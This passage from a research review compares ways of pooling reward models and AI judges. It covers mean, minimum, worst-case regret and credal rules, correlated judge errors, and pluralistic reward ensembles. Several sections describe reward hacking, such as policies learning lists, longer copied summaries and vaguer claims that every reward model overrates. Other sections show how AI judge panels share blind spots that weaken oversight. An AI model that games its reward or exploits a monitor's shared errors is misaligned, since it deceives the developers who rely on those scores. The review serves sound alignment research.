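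Minimizing worst-case regret over an ensemble can also favor the errors that a developer fears. Suppose the possible responses also include D, which the first reward model scores at 3 and the second at 0. The per-response minimum still selects C. The policy with the best worst-case value gives D 25% of the time and B the rest, while the policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives D 75% of the time. If D is a bad response that the first reward model greatly overrates, minimizing regret favors it because that model's score makes the loss from not giving D look so large. The budget δ limits this problem in Wang and colleagues' method, but an ensemble has no such limit unless the developer adds one.

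## What experiments with reward-model ensembles found

In October 2023, Coste and colleagues published the first study of reward-model ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. Eisenstein and colleagues followed two months later. Both found that five reward models work better than one, but they differed on the best pooling rule. Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules such as the minimum prevented failures that the mean allowed, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best choice.

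### A large model in place of human raters

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing how good the responses really are, and asking people throughout training would be too expensive. Coste and colleagues instead used a method devised by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. The gold model labels the pairs of responses used to train smaller reward models, and later scores the responses obtained by using those smaller models for selection or training.

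The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models in the main tests had 44 million. The five reward models in an ensemble learned from the same data with the same settings and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave 25% of the pairs the wrong label to imitate disagreement among human raters.

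For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With correct labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models. With the wrong labels mixed in, the gain was as much as 75%. In this noisier version, choosing by the mean led to overoptimization, so that beyond some point drawing more responses made the gold score worse. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no such decline. (The percentages depend on where the gold scores have their zero, so the shape of the curves is better evidence than the size of the gains.)

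The researchers also trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization in these runs, but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, and it barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. With noisy labels, the mean did best at a weight of 0.1.

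Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during PPO training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. Some of that difference is automatic, because the penalty rewards the policy for keeping the variance low. But the growth under the mean shows that the policy was drifting toward responses on which the models disagreed more, as it would if it were exploiting the errors of one or two of them.

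The benefits of ensembles persisted with more training data and with reward models nearly as large as the policy. A fourth reward model helped noticeably, but a fifth usually made little difference. The setup favors ensembles in one respect, because its wrong labels are scattered and don't push every reward model toward the same mistake. Human raters who all like long answers would push every reward model toward rewarding length.

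### Human preferences and separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. Their third task was writing news summaries that agree with the source. Their reward models were also more varied. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five models that each come from a different pretrained copy, and a "fine-tune ensemble" combines five fine-tuned from the same copy.

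The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of the same 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they didn't. Best-of-64 sampling raised the average score by 2.21 points when the model that chose the summaries also scored them, by 1.96 when the scoring model had the same pretraining, and by 1.68 when it had different pretraining. A developer who checks a reward model against another with the same pretraining will therefore miss much of the first model's overrating of its own choices.

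The researchers compared the ensembles by using a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy. On Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models, the win rate was 90% for the mean of a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for the mean of a fine-tune ensemble, and 85.3% for a single model. The next table gives the win rates for each pooling rule with pretrain ensembles, using best-of-64 sampling for the summaries and best-of-32 for the dialogues.

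| Task and reward-model size | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 68.5% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 79.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 75.9% |
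| Dialogue, 3 billion | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

Of the four rules, the mean had the highest win rate in five of the six rows, and the minimum had the lowest in five. But the minimum always beat a single model, and the choice of rule never changed the win rate by more than 2.4 points. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only for summaries with the smallest reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the models may be a bigger problem in that case.

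The PPO comparison covers the three rules other than the minimum. With the largest reward models, these rules performed similarly. With the smallest, even pretrain ensembles failed on the Reddit task once the KL penalty became weak, though less badly than a single model. Reducing the penalty's weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of a pretrain ensemble, and from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single model.

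These figures may also overstate how well the ensembles performed, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When PaLM 2, a separate language model, compared the responses, it detected more overoptimization in PPO training than the T5 evaluator had.

### Hacks that the whole ensemble rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined how training had changed the policies' writing. About half of the dialogue replies were now lists, compared with about 8% of those in the preference data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. The news summaries, which the reward models scored for factual accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer specific claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong.

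Training on an ensemble didn't stop any of this, because its members rewarded the same habits. According to the researchers, the scores within an ensemble tend to differ on borderline cases but can agree closely and still be wrong on responses unlike any in the training data. Optimization pushes the policy toward such responses, and all the models may extrapolate from the data in the same mistaken way.

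This part of the study used the mean. Using the minimum couldn't have helped where every reward model favored the habit. Lists are a less clear case, because the share of lists rose to about half for only three of the five policies trained on a single reward model. A cautious rule might have given more weight to the other two reward models.

### Why the studies differ on caution

The two studies differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the conflict to any one difference. The most obvious is the amount of optimization, since Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 responses and Eisenstein and colleagues from at most 64. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that if extreme errors are rare enough, a panel's average overrates its chosen response by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the log of the number of responses. Going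 from 64 responses to 12,500 raises that bound by about 50%, so a cautious rule has more overrating to protect against in the larger search.

The quality of the reward models probably matters too. In the first study, choosing by the mean caused overoptimization only after the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels, and the reward models in that test were tiny. In the second, caution helped in only one row of the table, one with the smallest reward models. Human preference data is also noisy, but its errors include tastes that many raters share, and taking the minimum of five models' scores doesn't remove a taste that all five have learned.

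Another explanation, from Hahami and colleagues, is that the minimum does badly when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike, because it ignores everything except the lowest score. The second study's results don't fit the part about similarity. With the largest reward models, the minimum trailed the mean by 1.7 points on summaries and 2.4 on dialogue in the pretrain ensembles, but by only 0.5 and 1.7 in the more uniform fine-tune ensembles. A more likely reason is that averaging helps most when the models vary, because their errors partly cancel, and taking the minimum loses that benefit.

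Hahami and colleagues also point out that the choice of rule matters less under a strong KL penalty if the same setting controls both the penalty and the degree of caution. Together, the two studies suggest that developers use the mean by default and consider a cautious rule when the reward models are weak, the labels are poor, or the system will optimize hard against the scores.

### What a larger ensemble can fix

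*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) presents a theorem that explains why averaging helps and where it stops helping. The paper considers a policy that perfectly maximizes its reward minus a KL penalty with weight λ. This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When the penalty is weak, small errors in the scores therefore become large errors in the policy. For example, if the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one increase by a factor of 2.7 when λ is 0.5 and 148 when λ is 0.1.

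The argument for ensembles has three steps.

1. Take two reward functions, r and s, and train a policy on each. The true rewards of the two policies differ by at most C × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (distance between r and s). The standard deviation and the distance are both measured on the starting policy's responses, and C depends on λ and on the range of the scores.
2. Suppose each reward model is an independent draw from the same training process. The distance between the average of n such models and the long-run average of the process then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
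3. The policy trained on the ensemble's mean therefore approaches, at the same rate, the true reward earned by a policy trained on that long-run average.

If the reward models' errors are unbiased, their long-run average is the true reward, and the ensemble approaches the best possible result as it grows. Going from five reward models to twenty halves the bound on the remaining shortfall. But if the training process always produces reward models that overrate long answers, their long-run average overrates them too, and a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to one that writes long answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues observed to this kind of shared bias.

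The theorem is more useful for its rate than for its numerical guarantees. In the worst case, C is e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute score. With scores between −1 and 1 and λ at 0.1, C is almost 5 billion, too large for the theorem to guarantee anything about an ensemble of five. The theorem covers only the mean, so it gives no reason to prefer the mean to the minimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles.

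A formula that Afrin and Shihab use shows how quickly the benefit of extra models can run out. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505σ². In one test, a panel of four models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the test measured the panel's errors against another model's scores, and any errors in those scores look like errors that the whole panel shares.

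### Newer comparisons

Two studies from 2026 compared the pooling rules again. Wang and colleagues, who proposed minimizing worst-case regret, trained a policy with half a billion parameters against a small reward model and checked the results with a larger one not used in training. Their baselines included GRPO, which scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The table shows the best improvement each method reached during training, averaged over five runs.

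| Method | Peak improvement on the held-out reward model |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, best version | 1.43 |
| GRPO, one reward model | 1.27 |
| PPO, one reward model | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Both ensembles did worse than PPO with a single reward model, which conflicts with the 2023 results. One possible reason is that the table lists each method's peak score, whereas Coste and colleagues compared scores at the end of training. A comparison of peaks doesn't measure whether a defense keeps quality from falling later, which would matter to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

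The worst-case value method considers a range of reward functions around one reward model, so its low score isn't evidence against taking the minimum of an ensemble. The result does support the complaint that protecting against every possible error in the reward scores can suppress real improvement. Regret's advantage depends on how the method is implemented. A simpler version, which gives its whole bonus to one sampled response, reached only 1.17, less than ordinary GRPO.

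Afrin and Shihab tested six rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a panel of five judges from three model families chose one. Taking the mean led to a correct choice on 12 of 120 test problems. Taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement, and weighting judges based on their error correlations each led to 13, and using the best single judge led to 9.

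A difference of one problem is no evidence for caution. Using all five judges beat using one by about 3 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The researchers also measured how far the scores of the chosen solutions exceeded their real quality, and only the correlation-based weights did as well as the mean. The test was hard for any rule because the small model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, and 59% of the problems had no correct solution among the 32.

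### Dropping disputed responses

The mean and the minimum both give a disputed response a score that the policy learns from. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried leaving such responses out of training. Their judges were prompted language models that each rated responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Suppose two judges rate a response 5 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other responses to the same prompt average 3. Training on the mean, 3.5, makes the response more likely, while training on the minimum, 2, makes it less likely. Liu and colleagues replace the disputed score with the average of the undisputed ones, 3, so the response has no direct effect on the policy. Their method resembles the decision rules that leave a choice open when the judges' credal set doesn't settle it, except that nobody reviews the case.

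In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The choice of judge alone made a large difference. Training with the same rubrics but five different judges produced scores from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training.

Averaging two judges led to a lower score than using the better judge alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone led to a score of 0.296 and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone to 0.338, while their average led to 0.307. Dropping the responses on which they differed by more than 30% of the scale, about 5% of the total, raised the average's score to 0.347. A second pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, led to a score of 0.330 when the researchers gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident. Also dropping disputed responses raised this to 0.364, the best result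 in the study.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the method is very sensitive to the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the first pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped and 0.330 with the 30% threshold. It scored 0.273 with a 35% threshold and 0.251 with a 15% threshold, which is below the model's score of 0.266 before training. Dropping 2% of the responses lowered the score while dropping 5% raised it, which is hard to explain, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. The reported HealthBench intervals cover variation from the choice of questions but not variation between runs. The researchers also chose the threshold using questions from the same benchmark they used for the final score.

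On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, each model was trained five times and the threshold was chosen on separate questions. The best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini both trained the policy and graded HealthBench, which could bias the evaluation. This is less of a concern because GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another model family, also ranked the best combination first.

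Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could discard a response because one judge detected a danger that the other missed. The policy then gets no signal to avoid such responses, whereas taking the minimum score would discourage them. They did not compare their filter with the minimum, so the study doesn't show which is better for safety. All three of these 2026 studies used policies far smaller than current frontier models.

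### The missing test of credal pooling

No published experiment appears to have compared averaging AI judges with pooling them by convex hull or intersection, in either training or oversight, and the closest evidence is indirect.

Best-of-n sampling with the minimum amounts to the maximin rule, one way to use the hull, when the system returns a single response. The 2023 and 2026 results for this method therefore apply directly to that rule, and they show an advantage over the mean mainly under heavy optimization with noisy labels. They provide no evidence about rules that can refer a response to a person, because the system always had to return a response.

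The PPO results are less relevant, because taking the minimum for each response during training is stricter than maximin. Wang and colleagues' worst-case value method considers all of the policy's answers to a prompt together, but its set doesn't come from a panel of judges.

Other work shares part of the idea. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) defines a credal set as the convex hull of the data distributions produced by every combination of labeler and environment, such as medical experts and the hospitals whose images they label. The hull covers every mixture of those distributions, which is useful when nobody knows which mixture a model will encounter in use. But the distributions describe training data, not several judges' verdicts on one response. *JudgeMoE* pools judges' distributions, using a small network to choose the weights for each case, but the result is a single distribution.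 The earlier experiment with five adapters compared a credal rule with an average, but its adapters answered questions rather than judging another model's responses.

The reward-model experiments don't provide even indirect evidence about intersection, because each reward model gave a single score. To test intersection, researchers would need to optimize a policy against judges that report ranges, then check whether the ranges still contain the right answer.

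## Error, ambiguity or differing values: what disagreement among judges means

Checking whether a judge's range contains the right answer assumes that a right answer exists, which isn't true for some disputed verdicts. The best way to pool the judges depends on why they disagree.

In one example from the benchmark in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a report states that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. Judges must decide whether the source supports the claim, and a judge that answers yes is wrong. They must also decide whether the source is relevant. The book covers Taylor series, but the instructions for this question also mention "supporting information", so yes and no are both defensible. In a hypothetical extension of this example, people rate whether the report should have cited a textbook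 or an easier introduction. Some want rigor and others want clarity, and neither group is mistaken.

### When a judge is mistaken

If the judges disagree because some have made mistakes, it is sensible to pool their judgments by voting or averaging, giving more weight to judges that did better on cases with known answers. If one judge in six overlooks the word "finite", the other five outvote it. But this works only if the judges tend to make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

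*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above random is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

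Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

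Judges also favor models that resemble them. In a test with nine judges, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. For every judge, the link between similarity and favorable marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. If the judges on a panel resemble the policy, they may therefore agree that the policy's mistakes are correct.

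### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures a panel by the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, k judges with an average correlation of ρ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) effective votes.

Kohli tested nine models from seven companies as judges on three sets of 1,000 questions about what follows from a short text or best explains it. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. On the first set, the correlation among the judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

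Two other studies used larger panels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on questions from Kohli's three sources and a different panel of 32 on comments that people had rated for toxicity.

| Study | Judges | Task | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Inference questions | 2.2–2.5 |
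| Kohli | 9 | Choosing the better of two responses | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | Shopping data labels | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Inference questions | 2.0–2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Toxic comments | 1.7 |

A panel with a low count can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members. Kohli's panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points on one set of inference questions and trailed it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. But a developer needs labeled cases to find out which judge is best. More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy Kohli calculated for independent judges.

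Choosing judges from different companies does not reliably reduce the correlation between their errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes, less than the 2.09 that the formula gives for seven judges with the original average correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

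Li and colleagues had more success by measuring the overlap directly. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges that made different errors and ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%, and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Because they chose and scored the panels on the same questions, the gains may be smaller on new ones.

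### Why a narrow credal set can be false assurance

The width of a convex hull measures how far apart the judges are, but if they share their errors, it is a poor measure of how far they are from the truth. On Kohli's first set of questions, all nine judges agreed on 319 answers, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Suppose nine similar judges put the probability of harm between 0.02 and 0.04. Releasing the response is worth +1 if it is harmless and −19 if it is harmful. The expected value of release is then 1 − 20p, which is at least +0.20 across the interval, so every decision rule that uses the interval favors release. But if 9% of the responses that get such verdicts are harmful, the expected value is −0.80. Adding judges of the same kind would probably change the interval very little. Averaging the estimates would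 lead to the same mistake, but an interval can be more misleading because it appears to allow for error.

The intersection pool is no safer, because an alarm based on empty intersections doesn't detect a blind spot that the judges share, such as the preference for lists that all the reward models had. To detect a shared blind spot, a developer has to have people review the disputed verdicts and also a random sample of the unanimous ones. If 9% of the unanimous "harmless" verdicts in the sample are wrong, the upper probability of harm for similar cases should be at least 0.09.

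Asking another language model for a second opinion may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language-model judges with two classifiers that output probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On the cases where one classifier was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 87% and 48%. They also calculated that passing the classifiers' uncertain cases to a language model would raise accuracy at most 2.7 points above that of the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Referring cases to a reviewer with different evidence, such as a person with relevant expertise or a judge that can search the web, is more promising.

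### When more than one answer is right

Some of what these studies count as error may be ambiguity. Kohli counts a judge as wrong if it gives the answer that 45 people chose instead of the one that 55 chose. Li and colleagues therefore also compared their panel's answers with the full spread of human answers. By that standard, the 32 judges did as well on the inference questions as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. But ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

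On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets with rating scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. But the human raters had followed each dataset's original instructions, while the judges read versions that the researchers had written. The judges may therefore have agreed because they all understood the scale differently from the human raters, rather than because they missed the same faults.

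The citation study's disputed cases also seem to be a mixture. A council of six judges made 1,248 decisions and split on 378 of them, 263 about relevance and 115 about factual support. A single judge dissented in 44% of the splits, and the council divided evenly in 12%. On the disputed cases, individual judges matched the human ruling 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on support. The judges split on relevance most often because the two questions overlap, as with the Taylor series. A reviewer's ruling on such a case depends on how the reviewer reads the instructions.

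When instructions are ambiguous, it is best to keep a separate verdict for each reading. In the Taylor series example, the source is relevant if relevance means covering the same topic, but not if it also means supporting the claim. Averaging the two verdicts gives 0.5, which is wrong on both readings. If every reading leads to the same action, the system can take that action. Otherwise, the developer should rewrite the instructions. With an ambiguous user request, however, the developer may be able to estimate how likely each meaning is and use those probabilities as the weights in a linear pool.

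### What forcing a single answer hides

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its answers with those of human raters, who must each choose one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that raters should instead mark every answer they consider reasonable (a "response set").

Forced choices can conceal very different opinions. Suppose that in one group, half the raters think a comment can only be called toxic and half think it can only be called harmless. In another group, every rater thinks both labels are reasonable and picks one at random. About half of each group will choose "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced answers reveal which sets of labels raters consider reasonable only if the options include a separate answer for every possible set. For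 a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

Forcing raters to choose a single label can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. Suppose all the raters consider both "harmless" and "toxic" reasonable labels for a comment, but 90% choose "harmless" when forced. One judge accepts only "harmless". Another accepts both labels but chooses "toxic" when forced. The first judge looks much better in a standard comparison of forced choices, but the second agrees with the raters that both labels are reasonable. A filter meant to block anything that could reasonably count as toxic would block this comment only if it used the second judge.

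Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial language models on eleven rating tasks, asking for both forced choices (a single answer) and response sets (every acceptable answer). The models handled ambiguity very differently. When they judged a summary's fluency and chose the negative answer, some would also have accepted the positive one about 10% of the time, and others 53% of the time. In a toxicity task with eight judges, Mistral Small's decisions were the most consistent with the human response sets, though it ranked seventh on forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first on forced choices, was 30% less consistent with the response sets than Mistral Small. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and reports that the standard method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse.

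However, the researchers simulated the human response sets in these tests because they had only people's forced choices. They tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The results show how badly standard validation can fail, but not how often it does. If people do behave this way, fixing the problem takes fairly little extra data. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items was enough to correct the rest of the forced-choice data almost as well as complete information would.

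Response sets also translate into lower and upper probabilities. If 20% of raters accept only "toxic", 30% accept both labels and 50% accept only "harmless", the share who would choose "toxic" if forced to pick one label is between 0.2 and 0.5. This interval comes from ambiguity in the question, so asking more raters won't make it disappear.

### When raters want different things

If people disagree because they have different preferences and the developer knows how many hold each view, a distribution is better than a set. Suppose 80% of users prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer brief ones, so the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers a detailed answer is 0.8. The convex hull of the two groups' preferences runs from 0 to 1, which discards what the developer knows about the groups' sizes. A linear pool weighted by the groups' shares keeps that information.

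The shares are often uncertain, though. If three out of four raters prefer one response, a standard 95% confidence interval for the population share runs from 0.19 to 0.99. If 80 out of 100 prefer it, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87. The raters may also differ from the system's users. A set of possible shares is then appropriate, but it represents uncertainty about how common each preference is, not about which preference is correct.

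Even with known shares, a system that always picks the more popular response gives the minority nothing. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore train several reward models and give each a weight. (This is Daniel Halpern, not Joseph Halpern, who wrote about the bags of marbles.) For any two responses, the ensemble's predicted share is the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first one. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

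average of (predicted share − actual share of raters)² ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and pairs of responses. If 70% of raters prefer the first response, and the reward models that prefer it have a total weight of 0.75, the squared error for that pair is 0.0025.

A small ensemble is enough in principle. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are. This is because we can draw k raters at random and use each one's preferences as a reward model. If a share p of all raters prefers one response in a pair, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one choice of 25 raters therefore has an average squared error of 0.01 or less. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is much harder. They prove that no fast method exists, even for a single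 prompt, unless P = NP.

They also prove a limit on how much weight a well-calibrated ensemble can give to extreme reward models, but the limit is weak when raters often disagree. In one of their datasets, an average of 63% of raters chose the more popular response, so even the best reward model would disagree with a random rater 37% of the time. The theorem guarantees that outliers have at most half the weight if an outlier is defined as a model that disagrees with raters more than three times as often as the best one. In this dataset, an outlier would have to disagree more than 111% of the time, which is impossible.

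In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, fitting each new one to the ensemble's remaining errors. They tested this on four datasets, three with human raters and one with preferences derived from model scores. Ensembles of two to four reward models usually had lower calibration error than any single model could achieve by always siding with the majority, and the gains leveled off at around six. This comparison favors the ensemble, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split. The ensemble's advantage is that each reward model can be used to train its own policy. Instead of training those policies, they had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed.

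Pairwise shares also leave out how preferences correlate across raters. If half the raters prefer brief answers and half prefer formal ones, the shares don't show whether these are the same people. Many different ensembles can therefore be perfectly calibrated to the same shares, and their reward models need not correspond to real groups.

### Proportional shares or the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to conflicting preferences. It uses a separate reward model for each group of raters and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward for the group that does worst:

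max over policies π of min over groups g of E_π[r_g].

This is maximin over a credal set that contains every weighting of the groups, so the groups' sizes have no effect. Suppose users get a reward of 1 from the style of answer they prefer and 0 from the other.

| Policy | Users who prefer detail (80%) | Users who prefer brevity (20%) | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
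| Detailed 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Detailed half the time (max-min) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Each user's preferred style | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The max-min policy would be the same if only 1% of users preferred brief answers. Ignoring a group's size is hard to defend when the dispute is about style, but it makes sense if a reward of 0 means that a response endangers someone, since a group's small size doesn't make it acceptable to endanger its members. Like worst-case optimization over an ensemble, max-min training needs scores with a common baseline.

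A calibrated ensemble can produce the second policy by choosing one of its member policies at random for each request. Halpern and colleagues also suggest letting users choose a policy, which produces the last row, or showing several answers together. None of these options is right for every dispute. If 5% of raters approve of a dangerous response, a system shouldn't give it 5% of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is sometimes safer.

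### When beliefs and values both differ

The hardest case is a group whose members disagree about both the facts and what they want. The two friends choosing between a film and an evening at home both prefer the film, but averaging their beliefs makes it look worse than staying in. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) proved in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* that choosing a different average can't solve this problem. Suppose two people maximize expected utility, and they differ in both their probabilities and their tastes, but their tastes are not exact opposites. A compromise with a single probability distribution and a single utility function can then respect every strict preference they share only by adopting one person's preferences completely.

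A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps to explain why. It implies that a compromise that respects the shared preferences must value each option at a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. Let the weights be a and b, and let the two people give an event the probabilities p and q. The first person's tastes then count relative to the second's in the ratio

ap : bq if the event happens, and a(1 − p) : b(1 − q) if it doesn't.

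One friend gives a probability of 3/4 that the film is a nature documentary rather than a heist film, and the other gives 1/4. With equal weights, the first friend's tastes count three times as much as the second's if it is a documentary, and a third as much if it is a heist film. A single utility function can't reproduce both ratios, because it assigns an outcome the same value whichever film is showing. The ratios are equal only if the friends' probabilities are the same or one friend has no weight.

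Levi argues in *Pareto Unanimity and Consensus* (1990) that a group need not respect every shared preference. His reason is that each friend chooses the film because of a belief that the other disputes. If they suspend judgment about their beliefs and tastes, they must also consider one friend's probabilities combined with the other's tastes. That combination gives the film an expected value of −3, so the group no longer has to prefer it.

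This reply is persuasive if the friends can look up what the film is about before they decide, but less so if they must choose now, because staying at home would leave both of them worse off by their own estimates. Similarly, if two judges in a release check approve a response for incompatible reasons, the conflict is a good reason to investigate but a weak reason to withhold the response.
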